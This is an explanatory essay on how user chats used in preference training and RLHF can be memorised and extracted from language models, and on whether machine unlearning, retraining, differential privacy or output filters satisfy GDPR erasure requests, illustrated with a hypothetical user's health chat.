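The last row used IPO, a close relative of direct preference optimisation (DPO), on two Gemma models, whereas the other rows used Gemini Nano-1. The small difference between 17.6% and 18.2% is therefore not meaningful. The gap between either figure and 0.9% is probably too large to come only from the change of model. However, models trained with direct preference learning reproduced hardly any of the file paths.

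A chatbot picks up little text from a reward model because it receives only scores for its own replies, not the reply that a person preferred. It could memorise the prompts it answers during reinforcement learning, but it memorised fewer than 0.5% of them even after 70 training passes.

The reward model learns directly from the preferred replies. In the experiment, it clearly separated the programs labelled good from those labelled bad. A provider that keeps its reward model therefore has a second model to assess for personal data, though outsiders can rarely query it.

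Reinforcement learning also did not erase everything the model had memorised earlier. Of 319 programs memorised through imitation, between 43% and 47% were still memorised afterwards.

### Alignment data drawn out of open models

In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) tried to extract training data as an attacker would. They gave OLMo 2, a model with published training data, only the special markers that open a user's turn and let it continue. Because developers usually introduce these markers in the later stages of training, the model tended to produce text resembling the data from those stages.

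The team generated a million samples and looked for each one's closest match among 939,000 imitation examples. They compared embeddings, which represent meaning, instead of letters. In one case the model had reproduced a maths question with different answer options. The embedding similarity was 0.986, but a letter-by-letter comparison gave 0.699, too low to count as a match. The researchers conservatively estimate that letter matching undercounts extractable data at least tenfold.

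The higher count needs careful interpretation in Anna's case. The researchers were concerned about competitors, who could still use a copied maths question with new numbers. A story about a different woman whose brother has lupus might also score highly, but it would reveal nothing about Marie.

They also tested Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning on maths problems, and found that it wrote out some of its training questions word for word. Training had raised the probability of the model producing some questions from about 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 100,000. Seeing such a question once would still take around 100,000 random samples, which is consistent with the low rates that Pappu and colleagues found. But the result shows that reinforcement learning can leave traces of its prompts in a model.

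Barbero and colleagues did not try to extract OLMo 2's 378,000 DPO examples. Their attack also requires the attacker to control the special markers, which ChatGPT and similar services do not let users do.

### The 2026 results on preference data

A newer study, *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), does test DPO. It examined whether a trained model reveals which of two replies a person had preferred. An attacker can guess some preferences even if the model hasn't memorised them, so the study subtracted the attacker's gain on new pairs from the gain on training pairs. If training raised the attacker's success from 55% to 75% on training pairs and from 55% to 65% on new ones, the memorisation advantage would be 10 points. Ordinary DPO gave an advantage of 7.4 to 9.8 points on three public datasets.

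Their private version of DPO randomly rescales each example's contribution to training, which cut the advantage to less than one point. At the setting they used, reversing Anna's choice could change the probability of any training result by a factor of at most e^0.5, or about 1.65. But one model with 3 billion parameters ranked 59.4% of new pairs as people had, compared with 64.8% under ordinary DPO. The method also protects only the choice between replies and assumes that the prompt is not sensitive, although Anna's prompt is the most sensitive part of her chat.

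Membership inference results support the same conclusion. *Exposing Privacy Gaps* (2024) argued that DPO models are more vulnerable than models trained through a reward model, because DPO tends to overfit the preference data. Yang, Liu and Li (2026), in *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization*, measured an AUC of 0.804 on a 2-billion-parameter model trained with DPO. They ran the test only three times, with at most 100 training examples each time.

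In *From Representation to Readout* (2026), researchers mixed 64 test problems into 640 training prompts and found a far stronger trace of them when a model learned by imitating the solutions than when it learned by reinforcement. However, these were maths problems with checkable answers, and a reward model trained on people's preferences might behave differently.

Reinforcement learning can nevertheless make it easier to extract data that a model memorized earlier. In *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026) asked DeepSeek-V3.1 for the email addresses of 200 employees of Enron, the bankrupt energy company whose emails are public. It recalled 15.5% of them. After reinforcement learning on trivia questions that contained no email addresses, it recalled 37%. It recalled none of the invented addresses used as a check,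 and it refused no less often than before. A company that trains a model further after testing it for leaks has to test it again.

### What remains of Anna's chat

If a model never contains personal data, as HmbBfDI holds, none of these differences matters. The EDPB treats the way a company used the chat as part of the evidence about whether the model contains personal data.

| How the company used the chat | What the chatbot learned from | Likely trace |
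|---|---|---|
| As an example to imitate | The text of a reply to Anna's message | Strongest, especially after several passes |
| For DPO | Both replies and her choice between them | Often strong, though it varied between tests |
| As a prompt for reinforcement learning | Its own new replies and their scores | Weak, though some prompts have resurfaced |
| Only to train a reward model | Scores for replies to other prompts | Weakest in the chatbot, stronger in the reward model |

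Whether the model holds personal data also depends on what the replies say. DPO adjusts how likely the chatbot is to give a particular reply to Anna's message, but does not directly train it to write the message itself. Developers often set up imitation the same way. The chatbot learns only to list blood tests if that is all Reply A does, but it learns to write Marie's diagnosis if the reply begins "Since Marie was diagnosed with lupus at 31". A filter that removes names from users' messages should therefore cover the replies too.

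The ranking in the table is fairly well supported, since different teams found that models memorised less through reward scores than through imitation, and there is a theoretical explanation for this. The percentages cannot be applied to Anna's chatbot, because they come from small or open models and from code, maths and public datasets. None of these experiments tested private conversations in a leading commercial model. A company may also use one chat in several of these ways.

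A provider could measure the risk in its own models by planting records of invented patients in the training data for each stage, some once and some ten times, and then trying to extract them from the finished model. Yang and colleagues used invented identifiers in a similar way. Anna cannot run such a test because she has no control model and does not know whether the company used her chat for imitation, for DPO or only for a score.

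## Whether unlearning can satisfy a deletion request

Suppose Anna asks for erasure after her provider has trained a chatbot on her question about her joints, and tests show that the model can repeat what she wrote about her sister Marie. The provider can find and delete the stored chat, but the model has no separate record of it to delete, because training spreads the effect of each chat over billions of weights. Machine unlearning techniques are meant to remove the influence of chosen training data without retraining the model from scratch. Whether they satisfy Article 17 GDPR depends on what they do to the weights and on what the law means by erasure.

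### One comparison, billions of small changes

When Anna preferred Reply A to Reply B, the reward model adjusted its weights to reduce its loss. The gradient of the loss determines the adjustment:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\text{loss} = -\big(1-\sigma(r_A-r_B)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta r_A-\nabla_\theta r_B\big)$$

Here θ is the full set of weights, and ∇r_A lists how much Reply A's score would change if each weight changed slightly. With scores of 1.2 and 0.4, the factor in front is 0.31. Training multiplies the result by a small step size and adjusts every weight that affects the two scores differently, which in practice is nearly every weight being trained. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts the chatbot's own weights in the same way. Jiang and colleagues put the gradient of a single DPO comparison at over 100 GB for a model with more than 30 billion weights. At that size, storing the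 separate adjustments for a million comparisons would take over 100 million GB.

Even with such a log, the company could not remove Anna's influence by subtracting her adjustment. A toy reward model might have one weight, which measures how strongly it favours replies that send people to a doctor. The weight starts at 0, the difference between the two scores equals the weight, and the step size is 1. Anna picks the doctor reply, so the weight rises by 1 − σ(0), or 0.5. Then another user, Bram, makes the same choice. The model now gives that choice a probability of 0.62, so the weight rises by only 0.38, to 0.88. Subtracting Anna's 0.5 leaves 0.38, but a model trained on Bram's choice alone would have a weight of 0.5. Anna's choice still affects the model because it made the adjustment for Bram's smaller. In a real model, her choice may have affected millions of later adjustments.

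### Why correcting the reward model leaves the chatbot unchanged

Even if the company manages to remove Anna's comparison from the reward model, the chatbot has already learned from the old scores and does not use the reward model when it answers users.

Suppose her comparison raised the score of replies that recommend blood tests by 0.01. With β at 0.1, the ideal chatbot becomes about 11% more likely (a factor of e^0.1) to give those replies, relative to replies whose scores did not change. Correcting the score afterwards does not change the chatbot's weights, so the company would have to repeat the reinforcement learning with the corrected reward model.

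In Chai Research's 2023 app, by contrast, the reward model selected each chatbot reply from four candidates, so a corrected reward model would have affected the next message.

*Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment* (2025) describes a rare method for unlearning in a reward model. It applies the gradients of the unwanted examples in reverse, then fine-tunes the chatbot separately. This extra stage confirms that the reward model and the chatbot need separate treatment. The reversed steps reduce the examples' influence but, as with Anna and Bram, do not generally produce the model that would have existed without those examples.

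### Retraining the whole model, or one shard of it

The surest method is to delete Anna's chat from the training data and retrain the model. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, measure all unlearning against this method. Unlearning is exact if the models it produces have the same probability distribution as models trained only on the remaining data. The definition compares distributions because training is partly random, so two runs on the same data can produce different weights.

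Chats usually enter a model after pretraining, so the company can often remove one by going back to the pretrained model and repeating only the later stages without it. Suppose pretraining cost $50 million and the later stages cost $2.5 million. Removing Anna's chat would then cost $2.5 million, which is a lot for one request but reasonable for 10,000 requests handled together.

SISA, which stands for "sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated", reduces the cost by planning for deletion. Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues published it in 2021. It works like this:

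1. The company divides the chats into, say, ten shards and trains a separate model on each.
2. It feeds each shard to its model in five slices and saves a copy of the model after each slice.
3. It combines the ten models' outputs when it uses them.
4. When Anna asks for erasure, it finds her shard, goes back to the copy saved before her slice, and trains again from there without her chat.

If the ten models together cost $2.5 million to train, each costs $250,000. Anna's chat is equally likely to be in any slice, so on average the company repeats 60% of one shard's training, which costs $150,000. The saving shrinks as requests accumulate, because twenty requests spread at random would affect about nine of the ten shards.

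When the chats are split among ten models, each model learns from only a tenth of them, and the company has to run all ten for every answer, which is expensive for a chatbot. The method is more practical for a reward model, since the company can average the ten scores, but a chatbot already trained with the averaged scores still has to be retrained after a deletion.

Another approach is for the company to record training precisely enough to replay it without the deleted chat. *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) tested this on models with up to 2.8 billion weights. The system saves copies of the model during training and logs the order of the examples, the random seeds and the learning rates. To delete an example, it returns to a copy made before the model saw that example and replays the rest of training with a blank in its place. After a random 5% of the examples were deleted, the replayed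 model matched a separately run reference in all 2,775,208,960 weights.

The reference run had the same blanks. When Abdullah X instead packed the remaining examples together to close the gaps, a smaller model ended up with different weights. Several models could therefore count as "the model without Anna's chat", and a court that ordered a company to produce one would have to accept any of them.

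Replay works only if the company kept the records from the start, and it saves little computation when the deleted examples are scattered through the training run. If 20 deleted examples fall at random points, the earliest is on average about 5% of the way through, so the company has to repeat the other 95%. The log can also keep a deleted example's identifier as a placeholder. If that identifier still leads to Anna's account, the company has to remove the link.

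### Gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation

Most unlearning methods for language models adjust the trained model to make the unwanted text less likely, instead of retraining it. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training, so each step lowers the probability the model gives to Marie's diagnosis. The steps stay equally strong however unlikely the text becomes, and they can damage the rest of the model. A chatbot might stop reproducing the sentence about Marie but also get worse at discussing lupus.

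Negative preference optimisation (NPO) weakens the push as it succeeds. *A Comprehensive Survey of Machine Unlearning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as DPO with only the rejected reply. For an unwanted text y, the loss is:

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\ln\sigma\left(-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right)$$

Each step is 2σ(β ln(π(y)/π₀(y))) times as strong as a gradient ascent step. This factor starts at 1. If β is 0.1 and each of a text's 100 tokens has become about 40% less likely, the logarithm of the ratio is about −50 and the factor has fallen to 0.013. Further steps then barely change the model, which limits the damage.

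Neither method fits Anna's rating well. If the company applies gradient ascent to her comparison, the reward model learns to prefer Reply B, the one that blames stress, when she only asked the company to stop using her opinion. Both methods also require the company to process her chat again to make the model forget it, so the company has to keep a copy until the work is done.

### Certified removal

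Certified removal comes with a mathematical guarantee that the changed model is close to a retrained one. Let Θ′ be the model after removal and Θ_R a model trained without the deleted data. Removal is (ε, δ)-certified if, for every set S of possible models:

$$\Pr[\Theta'\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[\Theta_R\in S]+\delta$$

and the same holds with Θ′ and Θ_R exchanged. If ε is 0.1 and δ is negligible, no outcome is more than about 1.11 times as likely under one procedure as under the other. Somebody who examined the model could therefore learn very little about whether Anna's chat had ever been in it.

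A method that Chuan Guo and colleagues published in 2020 removes a record's influence from simple models in which training leads to a single best set of weights. It uses the curvature of the loss to estimate what the weights would be without the deleted record, then changes them to those values. Random noise added during training hides the small error that remains. Large language models do not have a single best set of weights, so the method's proof does not apply to them.

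Certified removal might also work for some reward models. In *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, Cho and Sun (2026) freeze a language model and train only one linear layer on top of it to produce scores. With a standard penalty on large weights, that layer has a single best solution, so a company could in principle certify the removal of Anna's comparison. This would work only if the frozen model had not learned from her chat, and any chatbot trained on the old scores would still need separate treatment.

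### Limiting each chat's influence in advance

Differential privacy uses nearly the same inequality, but applies it during training. It guarantees that a model trained with Anna's record is hard to tell apart from one trained without it. If ε is small enough, the company could argue that it has nothing to remove when she asks for erasure.

The usual method, DP-SGD, calculates each example's gradient separately and shortens it if it exceeds a fixed length. It then adds enough random noise to hide any one example's contribution. This makes training slower and the model worse.

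Google pretrained *VaultGemma* (2025), a model with 1 billion weights, with differential privacy. Its guarantee has an ε of at most 2, so including or leaving out one sequence of 1,024 tokens changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 7.4, apart from a tiny δ. Google gave the model the first 50 tokens of about a million training samples and checked whether it continued with the next 50. It found no exact or near copies, whereas all the earlier Gemma models without differential privacy had reproduced some.

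| Model | Easy science questions (ARC-Easy) | General knowledge (TriviaQA) |
|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma, 1 billion weights | 51.8% | 11.2% |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion weights, no differential privacy | 71.3% | 39.8% |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion weights, from 2019 | 51.1% | 6.0% |

Google says VaultGemma performs about as well as models from roughly five years earlier that were trained without differential privacy. Comparing it with Gemma 3 somewhat overstates the performance lost to differential privacy, because Gemma 3 also benefits from a newer training recipe. The gap is largest on general knowledge, probably because differential privacy limits how much a model can learn from any one text, whether the text contains a rare fact or a private detail.

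The guarantee covers each sequence separately. Some documents appeared up to seven times in VaultGemma's training data. For seven copies of one sequence, ε could add up to 14, and the factor of 7.4 would become 1.2 million. To protect Anna, a provider would have to make the guarantee cover all her chats together.

Results for preference training are mixed. Jiang and colleagues applied DP-SGD to DPO on a model with 3 billion weights. Even at an ε of 16, which guarantees almost no privacy, the model ranked only 55% of new pairs of replies the way people had, compared with 64% for ordinary DPO and 50% for guessing. Training also took six times as long. Their own method reached 63.6% at an ε of 1, but it hides only which reply a person chose.

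Cho and Sun protect the whole record, including the prompt and both replies, by applying differential privacy only to the reward model. They trained on 32,000 pairs and tested on 8,000. Their reward model ranked 58.9% of the test pairs correctly with an ε of 0.5 and 59.7% with an ε of 2. Two methods that trained the chatbot itself with differential privacy scored 52–53%, though on a slightly different measure.

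This design also works for a chatbot that has already learned from the scores, because anything a company derives from a private reward model keeps the privacy guarantee as long as the company does not use Anna's chat again. If the company does reuse the chat, the ε values of each use add up and the guarantee weakens. *PrivMedChat* (2026) trains a medical chatbot on the same dialogues in three stages and adds the ε of each stage to get the total. Three stages with an ε of 2 each give a total of 6, or a factor of about 400.

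### How researchers test forgetting

TOFU, an early unlearning benchmark from 2024, consists of 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors, so a model cannot know about them from any other source. Researchers train a model on all the question-answer pairs, make it unlearn some, and compare it with a model that was never trained on those. They compare the probability each model assigns to the correct answer relative to wrong ones.

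MUSE, also from 2024, added tests of whether the model still repeats the text, whether it can still answer questions about the content, whether an attacker can tell that the text was in the training data, and whether the model remains useful. It also tests larger deletions and repeated requests.

Yoon and colleagues object that several later papers used TOFU without the retrained model and counted any failure to give the old answer as success. By that measure, a model that refuses every question about lupus would pass, even though a model that had never seen Anna's chat would still answer such questions, sometimes with words that overlap with hers. Conspicuously refusing to answer questions about Marie could even reveal that somebody had asked for her removal.

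A model's failure to answer is also weak evidence that the information is gone. Yoon and colleagues cite studies in which supposedly forgotten content came back after rephrased questions, a little further training, or quantisation, a routine way of compressing a model by rounding its weights. Rounding can undo unlearning because unlearning often moves each weight only slightly. If unlearning lowers a weight from 0.42 to 0.38 and the company then rounds to one decimal place, the old and new values both become 0.4.

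Abdullah X's replay has the strongest evidence for exact removal because its experiments compared the weights themselves. However, the models were small, and the experiments did not include reinforcement learning. No public test shows that a company can remove one user's chat from a leading chatbot without retraining.

### The case against relying on unlearning

In Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, a large group of computer scientists and lawyers argue that the word covers two different goals. One is to remove the effect of training data from a model, and the other is to suppress certain outputs. They identify five mismatches between what people want from unlearning and what it can do:

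- Suppressing an output does not remove the data behind it. A chatbot that declines to talk about Marie may still have her diagnosis in its weights.
- Removing data does not guarantee that the output disappears. A model can produce a phone number it was never trained on, because it has learned what phone numbers look like.
- A model is not the same as its outputs. If a user describes Marie's symptoms and family history, a retrained model may guess lupus from what it learned about other patients.
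- Nobody can control what people do with an output by changing the model.
- Unlearning can have side effects, such as worse answers on related subjects.

They also point out that someone has to decide which data should be forgotten. If a person asks for photos of herself to be removed, it is unclear whether that includes a family photo with her in the background. Anna's request raises the same problem, because the training data may include a reply that someone rewrote from her chat, or a message in which Marie describes the same diagnosis.

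The paper's conclusion is more moderate than its title. The paper argues that unlearning will probably never deliver full legal compliance, but that it can help if courts and regulators judge it as a reasonable best effort.

Yoon and colleagues accept the distinction. They would reserve "machine unlearning" for removing a precisely defined dataset, with a retrained model as the standard, and call the rest suppression, editing or refusal. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) also calls for separate terms. Clearer terms would help Anna, because a company that tells her it has "unlearned" her chat could currently mean any of these.

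The replay experiments show that targeted removal is feasible for small models if the developer plans for it. This partly answers the practical objection from Bogen and colleagues, who regard such removal as often infeasible for generative AI, but it does not help with models already in use.

Many of the paper's hardest examples also matter less for chats. It is hard to say which data a company would have to remove to make a model forget Spider-Man, but Anna's chat is a single record with a date. If her complaint is that the company trained on her health data without her consent, retraining without the record resolves it, even if the model can still predict that a woman with aching joints has lupus. Bogen and colleagues make the same point about consent. Marie's case is harder because she wants nobody to learn her diagnosis, whichever record it came from.

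### What the French regulator accepts

The CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (5 January 2026) gives the most detailed official answer. Under this guidance, people can exercise their rights over the training data and, if the model is not anonymous, over the model too. The company should tell them which of the two it has acted on.

The CNIL expects the company to check first whether the model has memorised anything about the person. The company may ask her for help, such as prompts she thinks reveal her data, and should have its own procedure for querying the model. Unlike with the logs, Marie does not need to know when Anna wrote or in what words, because she can ask the company to test prompts about "Marie Claes" and lupus. If the company cannot rule out memorisation, the CNIL recommends that it say so.

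The CNIL considers retraining the most effective remedy if the company still has the training data. The company can retrain periodically and handle many requests at once. If the next retraining would miss the deadline of one month, or three for complex or numerous requests, the company can filter the model's output in the meantime. After retraining, it should give its customers the new version and, if necessary, require them by contract to use it.

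If retraining would be disproportionate, the CNIL accepts filters alone, provided the company shows that they are effective and that users cannot get round them. It prefers filters that use general rules to detect and mask personal data, rather than a list of people who have objected. Such a list would be sensitive, and the gaps it creates in the output could reveal who is on it.

The CNIL would in principle let the developer of a large language model refuse an erasure request from a public figure whose role the model describes properly, because retraining is expensive. But if a model for insurers reveals how much one person received for a claim, the developer must offer a solution. Anna's chat is closer to the insurance case, since it is private and concerns health. The CNIL also warns that if unlearning techniques improve, a company may have to grant requests it can now refuse.

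Retraining a model to meet a deletion request requires the old training data, which companies often have to delete under the principle of storage limitation. The CNIL does not require companies to keep data they no longer need just to answer such requests, so a company that deletes promptly may have output filters as its only option.

### Whether disproportionate effort is a defence

Article 17 contains no general exception for disproportionate effort. Its exceptions cover matters such as freedom of expression, legal obligations, research and legal claims. The phrase "disproportionate effort" appears instead in Article 19, on telling recipients about an erasure, and in Article 14, on informing people whose data was not collected from them directly.

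The CNIL describes erasure as resulting mainly from people exercising their right to object. It treats the burden of retraining a model as relevant to whether a company has compelling grounds to refuse an objection.

That reading is reasonable for an ordinary chat about soup but much weaker for the question about lupus. If the company had no Article 9 exception for the health data, the processing was unlawful, and Article 17 makes that a separate ground for erasure with no balancing against the company's interests. The same is true if Anna withdrew her consent and the company has no other legal basis. The company could still appeal to the general principle of proportionality and to its freedom to conduct a business, which EU law also protects. But it would be arguing that it may keep unlawfully used health data because it chose a technology that makes deletion expensive. A regulator should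 be slow to accept that, especially if the company could have filtered out the chat before training.

The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would accept disproportionate effort as a defence for leftover sensitive data, provided the company blocked the output instead.

### Models trained unlawfully

Regulators can act even if nobody asks for erasure. According to EDPB Opinion 28/2024, they can fine a company that trained a model on unlawfully processed data, temporarily restrict the processing, or order the company to erase the unlawful part of the dataset. If that is not possible, they can order it to erase the whole dataset, the model, or both. In choosing a measure, they may consider factors such as its technical and financial feasibility, the risk to people, the gravity of the breach, and the amount of data. If retraining would fix the problem, that may count against ordering deletion.

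Whether a model can be used lawfully after a breach of data protection law depends on who uses it and what it contains. If the same company keeps using a model that still holds personal data, regulators decide case by case whether the breach makes the later use unlawful too. A company that relies on legitimate interest must include the breach in its balancing test.

A company that uses another developer's model has to assess for itself whether the developer trained it lawfully. It should look at where the data came from and whether a regulator or court has found a breach. A hospital that buys a chatbot after such a finding could hardly claim not to have known about the breach. The developer may also have to notify the hospital of any erasure.

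Even if the model is anonymous, so that the GDPR does not apply to its later use, the regulator can still impose penalties for the training. National law may be stricter. The EDPB mentions an Italian rule that bars the use of data processed in breach of data protection law.

The EDPB lists unlearning and filters among the measures that may help a company pass the balancing test for legitimate interest. For example, a company could let people report that a model repeats their data, then try to make the model unlearn the reported text. The EDPB does not say that unlearning would satisfy Article 17. Its July 2026 draft on web scraping also recommends measures against memorisation, but the draft excludes an organisation's own data, such as its users' chats.

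### The American deletion orders

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has gone further by requiring companies, in settlements, to destroy models as well as data. Lawyers call this remedy algorithmic disgorgement.

| Company | What the FTC alleged | What the settlement required |
|---|---|---|
| Everalbum (2021) | The photo app misled users about face recognition and kept photos from deactivated accounts | Delete the photos of deactivated accounts, and the face recognition models built with users' photos |
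| WW, formerly Weight Watchers (2022) | Its Kurbo app collected children's data without proper parental consent | Delete the data, destroy the algorithms derived from them, and pay $1.5 million |
| Amazon (2023) | Alexa kept children's voice recordings and did not fully honour deletion requests | Delete certain data, stop using data that users had asked it to delete to build or improve products, and pay $25 million |

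The Alexa case is the most like Anna's, because it concerned what people had said to an assistant and then asked the company to delete. It is also the only one of the three in which the FTC did not make the company destroy its existing models. Everalbum and WW were much smaller companies with more specialised models, which they could give up more easily. Three settlements are too few to prove a pattern, but the EDPB's concern for proportionality would probably also make European regulators far more willing to order the deletion of a reward model trained on medical chats than of a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users.

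All three companies agreed to their settlements, so no court tested the remedy. The orders also avoid the difficulty with unlearning, because a company that destroys a whole model doesn't have to find anyone's data in it. Canada's regulators asked OpenAI for a more precise remedy, to "untrain" data, but did not get it.

### Three readings of Article 17

Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to the "erasure of personal data", but the regulation does not define erasure. For a model, erasure could mean removing all influence of Anna's chat, removing any personal data that someone could extract, or only preventing the chatbot from revealing that data.

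| Method | Removes all influence? | Removes extractable data? | Prevents the output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining without the chat | Yes | Yes, unless another text contains the same details | Usually, though the model may still guess |
| SISA or exact replay | Yes, if planned before training | As for retraining | As for retraining |
| Certified removal | Almost, but proved only for simple models | Very probably | Probably |
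| Differentially private training | Never entirely, but limits it in advance | Very probably, if ε is small for all her chats together | Probably |
| Gradient ascent or NPO | No | Only if thorough tests support it | Often |
| Output filter | No | No | Yes, while the filter works |

Requiring companies to remove all influence goes beyond the text of the GDPR, though it would protect people most. The tiny changes that Anna's choice made to billions of weights are not information about her if nobody can learn anything from them. Under this reading, a company would also have to retrain a model that the EDPB considers anonymous, even though the GDPR does not apply to such a model. The strongest argument for this reading is that a company should not profit from data it used unlawfully, but regulators can deal with that through fines and deletion orders, which do not depend on Anna making a request.

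Filtering personal data out of a model's output is a sensible temporary measure, and the CNIL may be right to accept it where the risk is low, but it is hard to call it erasure. If Anna's provider only adds a filter, her personal data remain in the model's weights, and the GDPR counts storage as processing. Anyone who obtained the weights could also run the model without the filter. Supporters of filtering can cite a 2019 ruling in which the EU's Court of Justice required Google to remove certain results from searches for a person's name in its European versions, without requiring that the underlying information disappear everywhere. But the pages Google linked to belonged to other publishers, who might have good reasons to keep them online, whereas Anna's provider put her chat into the model itself.

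Removing extractable data fits the law best, because the test for erasure is then the same one the EDPB uses to decide whether a model contains personal data. The company would have to test the model for Anna's and Marie's details, remove them, and test again after the removal and after any compression or further training. Since the company must be able to demonstrate compliance, doubtful results should count against it.

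On that reading, Anna's remedy depends on how the company used her chat. If the company used it only to train a reward model, it could delete or retrain that model and test the chatbot for the little information from the chat that might have reached it. If the chatbot learned to imitate a reply that mentions Marie's diagnosis, the company should filter the chatbot's output at once and repeat the later stages of training without the chat.

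Companies replace their models often, but waiting for the next version resolves Anna's request only if that version starts from weights that were never trained on her chat. A company that builds each version on the last passes on whatever the old one memorised. The same can happen if it trains a new model on the old one's answers. To honour Anna's request, the company has to know which of its models descend from the one trained on her chat.
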